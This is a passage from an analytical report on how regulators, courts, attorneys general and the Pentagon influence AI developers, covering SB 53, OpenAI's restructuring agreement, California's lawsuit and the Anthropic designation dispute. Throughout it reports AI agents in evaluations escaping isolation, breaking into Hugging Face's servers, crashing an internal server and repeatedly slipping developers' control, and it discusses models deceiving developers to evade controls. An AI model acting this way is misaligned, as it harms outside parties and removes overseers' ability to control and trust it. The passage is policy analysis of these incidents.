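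The Hugging Face attack exposed a different weakness: a model can break into another company's servers without causing what SB 53 defines as a critical safety incident. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the attack fell outside the law's disclosure rules, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. The law recognises four kinds of critical incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

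On 21 August OpenAI, which had not supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. Its proposal covered conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. This wording would not cover a model that took over OpenAI's own systems. In September Newsom went further and asked state agencies how to widen incident reporting and require independent checks of companies' frameworks (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). California published its recommendations on 18 November (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026). They are proposals for legislation and are not yet binding.

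California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under two existing state laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Bonta says in the complaint that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. California seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. At one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost each defendant $200,000, although the state may count violations differently. Bonta also wants a court order requiring safer development and testing, which is a larger threat to a company of OpenAI's size.

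This case gives some support to both sides of the argument about disclosure. Bonta is using OpenAI's public statements against it, alleging that its safety promises were deceptive. He has also asked the court to apply standards that OpenAI did not write, which Edelman's theory would not predict at this stage. But OpenAI's response, quoted in KSL's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, lists independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying misbehaving agents. A judge who treated the existence of those measures as proof of adequate care would be doing the same as the judges Edelman describes. No court has ruled on the case.

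### Anthropic's draft of a federal law

Developers also influence the laws. Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million. He later said the company had argued for a stronger law than the one California passed.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* summarises its terms. Developers would publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and independent evaluators would assess them periodically. The developers could pay these evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The government could block a model only if it posed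 a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion in Anthropic's draft resemble those in SB 53, which help define the risks a company must plan for and disclose. California set its threshold high to keep that reporting duty light, but a similarly high threshold in Anthropic's draft would limit when the government could use emergency powers to stop a model.

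Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. The legal analyst Charlie Bullock, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the draft gave the government much weaker powers to write rules and to shut a model down in an emergency. He still considered it a reasonable safety bill, with better access for auditors, and thought the weaker powers might be justified because a president could abuse stronger ones against a disliked company. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was protecting itself from enforcement and would give up important state laws for too little in return.

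Anthropic answered within days. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the company would revise the section on state laws to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He defended overriding some state rules, partly because some members of Congress would not pass a bill without it. iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026) adds that he promised to reconsider the danger thresholds and to propose measures to keep developers from choosing the most lenient auditor. It also reports the opposite complaint from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who thought the bill would burden start-ups.

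The criticism almost certainly caused these promises, since Cimino addressed it point by point. Leaving states in charge of evaluator standards and shutdown rules would be a real concession. But Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Cimino had treated a bad bargain as a problem of wording. When iXBT reported on 22 October, Anthropic had not yet produced a final version of the bill.

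## The attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

California's SB 53 leaves each developer to write its own safety framework, but in 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated some of OpenAI's rules directly with the company, including what its directors may consider when deciding safety questions. They could do this because a charity controlled OpenAI and the company wanted to restructure.

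### The plan and the campaign against it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. It later created a for-profit company to raise money, but the non-profit controlled that company and investors' profits were capped. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the company into a public benefit corporation, a business that must pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit would have kept shares but lost control. It would have run "charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science", so Not For Private Gain questioned whether even the non-profit would keep its original mission.

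Elon Musk, the main funder of the early non-profit, was already suing. He accused Altman of betraying their shared vision and sought his removal, as Fortune (2026) reported when the case came to trial. The consumer group Public Citizen had asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to review OpenAI's non-profit status. In April 2025, more than fifty organisations petitioned Bonta to halt the conversion. That month, former OpenAI employees, AI researchers and law professors published the open letter that began the Not For Private Gain campaign.

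On 5 May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control. Its chair, Bret Taylor, said the company had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of both attorneys general. Companies seldom credit outsiders so openly, but Taylor's statement does not show how much the campaigners influenced the decision. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), published that October, Bonta's office had been investigating for a year and a half, so its investigation began long before the April letters. Ten days after the reversal, OpenAI (2025) still rejected its critics' view of its legal duties, telling Bonta that many of the petition's legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

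### Why charity law mattered

A charity has no shareholders who can sue when its directors neglect its purpose, and the intended beneficiary of OpenAI's charity is humanity. The law instead makes a public official responsible for holding directors to that purpose. California's attorney general is primarily responsible for making charities follow their founding documents and for protecting their assets. This includes charities that, like OpenAI's, operate in the state but are incorporated elsewhere. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also had a say in the restructuring because OpenAI is incorporated there.

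OpenAI wanted both attorneys general to agree not to object, since an objection could have delayed the restructuring in court. This meant the attorneys general could ask for something in return. Greg Casar had nothing comparable to offer or withhold when he wrote to Anthropic.

Charity law protects a charity's purpose and assets, and does not specifically address dangerous AI. But OpenAI's founders had made benefiting humanity the charity's purpose, so Bonta could treat a safety question as a question of whether the charity was keeping to its mission. He could not have done this with Google or Meta, however dangerous their models, because no charity controls them.

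The pending review also gave the two attorneys general influence over matters largely unrelated to corporate structure. In September 2025, after parents blamed ChatGPT for their teenage son's suicide, the attorneys general met OpenAI's lawyers and sent the company a joint letter about child safety, according to The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. Later that month, Bonta said he was "encouraged" by a conversation with Altman and by the company's response, as Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following week. The parents' lawsuit was reason enough to introduce them, but OpenAI also needed the two officials' goodwill.

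### What campaigners wanted and what the officials obtained

The restructuring went ahead on 28 October 2025. The petition, as described in the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, had been mainly about money, while Not For Private Gain was more about control and the mission.

| What campaigners wanted | What the attorneys general obtained |
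|---|---|
| A halt until Bonta had calculated the full value of the charity's assets | OpenAI's assurance that the deal was financially fair to the charity |
| A transfer of that value to independent non-profits | A stake of about 26%, then worth about $130 billion, for the existing non-profit |
| Continued control by the non-profit | Control through the power to appoint directors |
| A company that puts the mission first | The mission in the company's charter, as the only permitted consideration on safety and security |

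The figures for the stake come from Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The petitioners had feared that investors would gain more than $300 billion of the charity's assets. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that includes some of the petition's supporters, later asked Bonta again for an independent valuation, according to the Economic Security Project.

Not For Private Gain still calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public". The restructuring removed the cap on profits, and safety is now the only area where the mission must override every other interest. The campaign nevertheless considers the safety rule the most important concession.

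### The terms that govern decisions

Most of the detail is in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on 27 October. Delaware issued a statement with similar terms.

The non-profit's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. This power comes from a special class of shares, so it does not depend on the size of the non-profit's stake, which campaigners estimate may have fallen to about 22% when the company raised money in March 2026. The non-profit's board could give up the special shares, however, and the memorandum lets the same people sit on both boards.

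On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Suppose a new model passes all its tests, but a director worries that it sometimes hides its mistakes from users. Delaying its release by six weeks would cost $400 million in sales. The directors could not consider that loss when deciding whether to delay, though they could consider sales when setting a subscription price.

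This rule is strong, but its scope is uncertain because OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as a safety or security issue. The rule also applies to directors, who see only a small part of what the company does. If engineers treat a crashed server as a maintenance problem and restart the test that crashed it, the directors may never consider whether it was a safety or security issue.

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the non-profit. It can require safeguards or halt a release even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend board meetings and see the board's papers. The company also had to sign a contract that effectively gives the committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.

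OpenAI, not the attorneys general, created this committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member, as Fortune (2024) reported. The board defined the committee's authority that September, and the memorandum describes the right of approval as "consistent with current practice". The states made the arrangement harder to undo. A board can normally repeal its own resolution, but OpenAI must now notify Bonta before it makes any material change to the committee's authority.

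Bonta must also receive at least 21 days' notice before the non-profit consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in its own special rights, or a move out of California. He can hire experts to review any of these at the non-profit's expense. He has no veto, but three weeks is long enough to go to court. Senior staff must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a non-profit board committee twice a year, which makes the agreement a structural coupling in Luhmann's sense.

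This is close to what Teubner meant by reflexive law. The officials settled who decides, what those people may consider, and whom they must inform, without setting an acceptable level of risk or telling OpenAI which models to release. OpenAI itself decided to sign, as Luhmann's theory requires, but officials negotiated the terms. If a director ignores lost sales because the charter requires it, outsiders have helped determine how that director decides.

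### Has the committee stopped anything?

The best evidence comes from Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally requested model delays, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He also said nobody had pushed back. So the committee has changed when OpenAI released models, which is more than the public record shows for any outside evaluator.

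Kolter's testimony is much weaker evidence that the attorneys general caused those delays. The public does not know which models he meant, when the delays happened or how long they lasted. The committee has had its powers since September 2024, so one or both delays could have come before the agreement. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee's authority, or that it asked only for short delays that did the company little harm.

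In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The decision was a sacrifice, announced the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. But Saachi Jain, who runs safety systems at the company, did not mention the committee in the public explanation reported in Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. In November OpenAI cited the model as an example of its caution and again did not credit the committee. It wrote that its safety determinations "may be" reviewed by its internal advisory group and overseen by the committee, which is surprisingly loose wording given that the committee has a right of approval.

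The Hugging Face attack was a harder test because it resulted from decisions about evaluations. On 27 June, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on those evaluations.

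The committee's remit covers developing models as well as releasing them, so it could have intervened. There is no public evidence that anyone told it about these events beforehand. OpenAI later gave it oversight of the investigation. Its members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the non-profit employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although the memorandum entitles it to staff and resources for its mission. At the trial, Taylor described the non-profit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If the directors share that view, they are less likely to look for problems at the company.

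Outsiders can verify few of the terms. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain assessed twenty of OpenAI's commitments and rated only five as fulfilled without qualification. It presumed that OpenAI was keeping eight more, mostly because it had seen no sign of a breach. It considered three potentially broken, including the rule that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety questions. The rating on that rule is inferred from the incidents, since the public has no record of what the directors discussed.

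### A second independent director

The agreement had a clearer effect on a personnel decision. When OpenAI restructured, Kolter was the only member of the non-profit's board who did not also sit on the company's. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) confirms that both states required a second such director within a year. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince, business executives whose companies are OpenAI customers, but it put each of them on both boards.

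On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, the non-profit appointed Paul Christiano. He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, helped develop the method of training models from human feedback, and later advised the US government on testing AI. The OpenAI Foundation, as the non-profit is now called, also put him on the Safety and Security Committee and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. The foundation said in its announcement that the appointment built on commitments made during the reviews by the attorneys general.

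The deadline explains well why OpenAI appointed somebody, but not why it chose Christiano. The officials had required a director who sat on only one board, and a banker with no interest in AI safety would have qualified. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website that graded the company after a year, suggests that the appointment was a public relations move during the uproar over the Hugging Face attack. Both explanations could be true, since the agreement created a vacancy and the uproar may have made a well-known safety researcher the most attractive person to fill it. Whatever OpenAI's motive was, Christiano is likely to ask different questions than a banker would, though nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards.

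### California's lawsuit

Bonta announced an investigation into OpenAI in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. On 16 November he sued the company and the OpenAI Foundation, the charity he had relied on to oversee the company.

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta blames the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's culture, which he says puts growth ahead of safety. He alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and kept testing although it had evidence that its safeguards were too weak. He also alleges that it misled the public by claiming to test models in secure environments under close monitoring.

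OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it reported to his office, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). International Business Times UK notes that the larger figure does not represent 80 confirmed cyberattacks. One incident in the complaint involved non-public data from Australian government websites.

OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" about what AI agents can now do, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered the lawsuit in similar terms. He told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem all the major developers had found, and that the company had worked extensively and transparently to understand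 it.

Pusateri is right that other developers' models, including Anthropic's and Meta's, have got into outside systems. But faulty set-ups had left those models connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI's broke out of isolation. His point is therefore only a partial answer to the suggestion that OpenAI is uniquely reckless, and a poor answer to the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told the public about its own testing.

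Bonta's claim about culture will be difficult to prove, and the culture will be even harder to remedy, because a judge can order a company to monitor every test but not make its staff care less about growth. OpenAI could also cite the training pause and the unreleased model as evidence that it sometimes puts safety first, though both came after the attack.

### Did the terms fail?

The lawsuit makes the agreement look weak. For a year, OpenAI's charter had required directors to ignore profit when making safety decisions, and a committee had the power to intervene. If Bonta's allegations are true, neither stopped the company from repeatedly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

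The provision for regular meetings may have failed more clearly. OpenAI had agreed to give Bonta's office "timely information about its operations" before each one. Yet he complains that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Nobody has published what happened at the meetings, or confirmed that they took place. OpenAI says it learned of its agents' part in the attack from Hugging Face, so it could not have warned Bonta about the attack at a meeting, but it could have told him about the earlier escapes it knew of.

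The agreement left the state free to act. Bonta had expressly reserved all his rights, so OpenAI cannot easily argue that he approved its safety arrangements when he allowed the restructuring. But the agreement deserves little credit for the lawsuit, because Bonta sued under consumer protection and public nuisance law, which also apply to businesses with no charitable parent. He could have sued even if he had never negotiated with OpenAI.

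The terms seem to have been more incomplete than ineffective. They govern decisions that reach the directors, and the committee has delayed releases that it reviewed. But the decisions that led to the Hugging Face attack were about whether to stop a suspicious test and when to restart it, and employees apparently made them without asking any director. The memorandum doesn't require staff to report every escape to the committee within a day, which would have addressed this gap.

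A court could now impose more specific obligations. OpenAI wrote in November that it considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access, and that it has cut its research clusters off from the internet. OpenAI can reconnect them at any time unless a judge orders it to keep them offline.

The agreement will be tested again when OpenAI sells shares to the public, which its finance chief expects in 2027 or sooner. New investors may dislike that the board must ignore their interests on some questions and that a committee can stop a product they are counting on. If OpenAI wants to satisfy them by weakening the non-profit's special rights, it will have to tell Bonta's office three weeks before the non-profit consents.

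## A demand refused: the Pentagon and Anthropic

The attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI because the company wanted their agreement. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had more leverage over Anthropic because it was a customer and could also blacklist the company. The department wanted fewer limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic refused to drop two limits, so the department designated it a supply-chain risk and excluded its products from military work. In late November the two sides were still in court, and Anthropic had not dropped the two limits.

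### The demand and the threats

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Military users had looser terms than ordinary customers and could, for example, use Claude in offensive cyber operations. But their terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself.

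In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put such a clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop two of them.

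Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended its restrictions in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He objected to mass surveillance on principle. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI.

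The department did not want a supplier to restrict what it could lawfully do. At a meeting on 24 February Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 5 pm on Friday 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

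Amodei publicly refused the demand on 26 February, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" accept it. He called the threats contradictory because one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that Claude was essential. They are less contradictory than they seem, since a military has most reason to worry about a supplier it depends on. Still, it makes little sense to force a company to supply software if you think the company might sabotage it.

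On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the department and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

### Two courts and two answers

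Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on 9 March.

| | 2010 procurement law | 2018 supply-chain law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Court | Lin's, in San Francisco | A federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling on the designation | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |

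Lin found no good reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage its models. Once the department has installed a Claude model, the company cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. She also pointed to an email from Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for the designation. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael was still discussing contract wording with Amodei and wrote "I think we are very close here". Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of a critic and had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

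In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit did not need to find a bad motive, because it was enough that Anthropic could restrict what Claude did. The majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had sometimes stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Lin had described one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. She found no sign of malice, and Anthropic had helped to fix the problem.

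The majority also rejected the free-speech claim. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the judges' observation that Anthropic had campaigned for limits since its founding while the department kept buying from it. Negotiations continued even after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and the department acted only when he refused the contract term.

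Other developers would draw different lessons from the two rulings. If Lin is right, a company that refuses quietly may be safe, but on the majority's account the refusal itself was enough. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction it dislikes. The law firm's summary adds that even a software provider that can cut off customers for not paying might qualify for designation.

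On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials supported the request, arguing that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, and two days later the court had still not decided. Morse predicted that it would agree, because it had overturned rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

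Meanwhile, the department can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on department work. Huamani (2026) explains in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the appeals ruling does not stop other agencies from using Claude.

Parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. By April, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying the company's Mythos model, according to news reports that Lin cited. Four days after the appeals ruling, Anthropic signed the White House accord on AI safety. But in September the department was about to finish moving its classified work to other models, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). On 20 November Michael said the department was not using Claude for "war activities" and still called the company a supply-chain risk,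 as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### Why Anthropic could refuse

The limits were already among Anthropic's decision premises, the settled rules and goals that guide its later choices. Its mission, staff, other revenue and reputation may also have helped it keep them.

Anthropic told Lin's court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A company in a lawsuit has reason to say such things, but the two limits had been in the department's terms from the start, so Anthropic did not invent them for the dispute. Despite the same mission, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy it published on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. It cited its concern for safety both for keeping the limits and for dropping the promise, so an outsider who knew only the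 mission could not have predicted either decision.

The evidence about staff is mostly indirect. *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Amodei had long discussed his thinking openly with employees on Slack. On 27 February he wrote to them that Anthropic had held its "red lines with integrity". He evidently cared what they thought, but we can't tell from this whether many would have left if he had given in. Clearer evidence comes from a competitor, OpenAI, where many employees signed open letters supporting Anthropic's position. AI researchers can change employers easily, so a company that wants to recruit them has a reason to care about such views.

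Revenue is a more complicated explanation. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, which Anthropic could afford to lose, but the designation threatened its sales to other companies. In court Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions could cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the department, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions.

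Anthropic had an incentive to give the court a high estimate, and Lin limited the damage by suspending the measures before her court on 26 March. Investors were not put off for long. Anthropic later raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and its stock-market listing on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, the most in history according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. But Amodei could not have known in February that this would happen, so the refusal is harder to explain by profit alone than anything Anthropic did over Fable 5 or Glasswing. A profit-seeking company could still have refused if it expected to win in court and to gain customers and recruits by standing firm.

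Reputation probably mattered in two ways. Refusing brought Anthropic public support, including chalk messages of encouragement outside its headquarters, though Amodei could not count on that beforehand. Accepting the department's clause would have been a very visible reversal, because he had already committed himself in public. His January essay had called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he had discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February, two weeks before he would have had to accept the clause. Michael accused the company of using the negotiations for public relations.

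We cannot tell which of these mattered most, because they all favoured refusal. A harder test would be the same demand from a customer that provided a third of Anthropic's revenue.

### What Anthropic conceded

Anthropic made its most important concession before the public dispute, when it agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use. The department had therefore gained a lot through private negotiation. In his public refusal, Amodei offered to keep supplying Claude on those "expansive terms" for as long as necessary.

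In a message to staff on 27 February, Amodei described the safeguards in OpenAI's new agreement with the department as "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the department said about them as "straight up lies". He also thought the department disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump. The Information published the message on 4 March. The next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the message's tone and said that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He offered the government Anthropic's models at nominal cost during the transition but did not withdraw either limit.

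Albergotti, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the leak spurred officials to carry out their threat. The leak cannot have caused the formal designation, which Hegseth had signed the day before, but it may have helped to end the talks. Michael had been optimistic on the morning of 4 March, and by 6 March he had announced that there was no active negotiation. Anthropic could apologize without changing any rule about what Claude could be used for, but by then an apology was not enough to bring the department back to the talks.

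### OpenAI's agreement

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* that OpenAI accepted the "any lawful use" wording hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI said it had made explicit that existing law prohibits domestic surveillance. Sceptics replied that the government has often treated buying and analysing Americans' data in bulk as legal. Intelligence agencies may also process data about Americans that they collect "incidentally" while watching someone else. A contract that bars only unlawful surveillance permits the practice that worried Amodei most.

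Within a week OpenAI admitted that the deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic", and it renegotiated some terms to further restrict intelligence agencies' use of its models. Criticism most likely prompted the changes, because OpenAI had only just signed the deal and conceded that it looked bad. Some of that pressure may have come from its own employees, who had publicly backed the limits Anthropic was defending. Employees of OpenAI and Google still supported Anthropic after the amendments, and on 13 March some of them filed a brief on its side in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

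On 8 July OpenAI published principles for its national security work. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its contracts with the department allowed no mass domestic surveillance, no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. The first two cover both of the limits for which the department had punished Anthropic.

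Perhaps the department accepted from OpenAI what it had refused from Anthropic, which would support Lin's view that it was really punishing public criticism. Or the contracts may allow more than the summary suggests, for example by defining surveillance as whatever the law already forbids. OpenAI may also have gained more by accepting the department's principle first and amending the details later. But Anthropic's refusal had made those two limits the standard for judging OpenAI's deal, which helped OpenAI's critics.

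### Who should set the limits

The government argues that officials who answer to voters, not an unelected executive like Amodei, should decide how the country fights. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported in April. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington. It argues that a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarises the brief).

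Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to exceed one of the limits. Anthropic had offered this as an exception to an otherwise complete ban. But a commander with missiles approaching cannot wait for an executive to answer the phone, which is why an army would not want to rely on a supplier's consent.

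Michael also worried about the values that Anthropic trains into Claude. He said on a podcast that he did not want Lockheed Martin to design weapons with a model that might have a "policy bias". Deleting a contract clause would not remove such a bias. The department can test each model before using it. Lin noted that the record did not explain why testing would be insufficient, but tests can miss things.

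These are good reasons for the department to buy from someone else. Neither Anthropic nor Lin disputed its right to do so, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. But they are weaker reasons for trying to stop every military contractor from doing business with Anthropic. Congress is also elected, and Lin found that the law it passed, which Hegseth cited, didn't give him that power. A contract for "all lawful uses" also doesn't settle who decides what is lawful. If the department wanted to build profiles of a million Americans from purchased records, its own lawyers would usually be the first to judge whether that was legal, and a court might never hear about it.

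The argument from elected authority becomes stronger as the number of capable suppliers falls. Hegseth said in February that he had many suppliers to choose from, so Anthropic's refusal denied the military only one product. If only one company could supply what the military needed, its terms of service would constrain national policy, and legislators would have a much stronger claim to write them.

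The dispute also gives reason to doubt that developers will become safer if outsiders have more influence over them. The researchers who objected to Fable 5's hidden limit, the regulators who confronted xAI and the attorneys general who negotiated with OpenAI mostly wanted more openness or restraint, whereas the department wanted less restraint and could do more damage than any of them. A developer that gave way to whichever outsider threatened it most would have accepted Hegseth's terms on 27 February. Anthropic's ability to hold to its own rules protected the two limits, but it also let the company only partly answer Greg Casar's questions about its internal incidents.

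It therefore matters which outsiders have power over a developer, and over which decisions. The mission-only rule for OpenAI's directors could in principle protect the company from the demands of customers as well as shareholders, but outsiders cannot tell whether the rule applied when OpenAI accepted the department's wording within hours. People who think the department was right can reasonably see Anthropic's refusal as a failure of accountability. But they would need to explain why a company should answer to the department rather than to the states, legislators and researchers who have asked it for more caution.

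## What experiments in other industries measured

Nobody can say which of Anthropic's reasons for refusing the Pentagon mattered most. Most of the AI cases have this problem, because each happened once and no second company received a different message. Economists who study factories and building sites can compare hundreds of firms. In a few studies, firms came under outside scrutiny at random or nearly at random.

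### Why lotteries and cut-offs help

In testimony to Congress titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine (2012), a professor at Berkeley's business school, explained why comparing inspected firms with uninspected ones is a misleading way to test whether safety inspections work. Inspectors often go where someone has just been hurt, so inspected firms have more injuries, but the inspections did not cause them. Comparing the same firm before and after an inspection can instead make inspections look more effective than they are. Suppose a warehouse usually has four injuries a year, has nine in a bad year, and is then inspected. If it has four again the next year, the inspection seems to have prevented five injuries, although the number would probably have fallen anyway.

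Choosing which firms to inspect by lottery avoids both errors. Careless managers and unlucky years will then be about equally common among inspected and uninspected firms, provided both groups are large. This makes the inspections the most likely explanation for any large difference that appears later.

A cut-off can work nearly as well as an experiment. Suppose an agency publicises every fine of $40,000 or more. A firm fined $39,500 and one fined $40,500 are probably about equally dangerous, but only the second gets publicity. Comparing such firms measures the effect of publicity if nobody can choose which side of the line a firm falls on. The result applies only to fines near the line, so we learn little from it about a firm fined $2,000.

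Levine also warned about judging voluntary programmes by their members' results. Members of one American workplace safety scheme have injury rates far below their industry averages, but firms need a below-average rate to join, so the gap alone doesn't show that the scheme reduces injuries. The British privacy regulator's record of ten successes out of ten had a similar flaw.

### Random inspections in California

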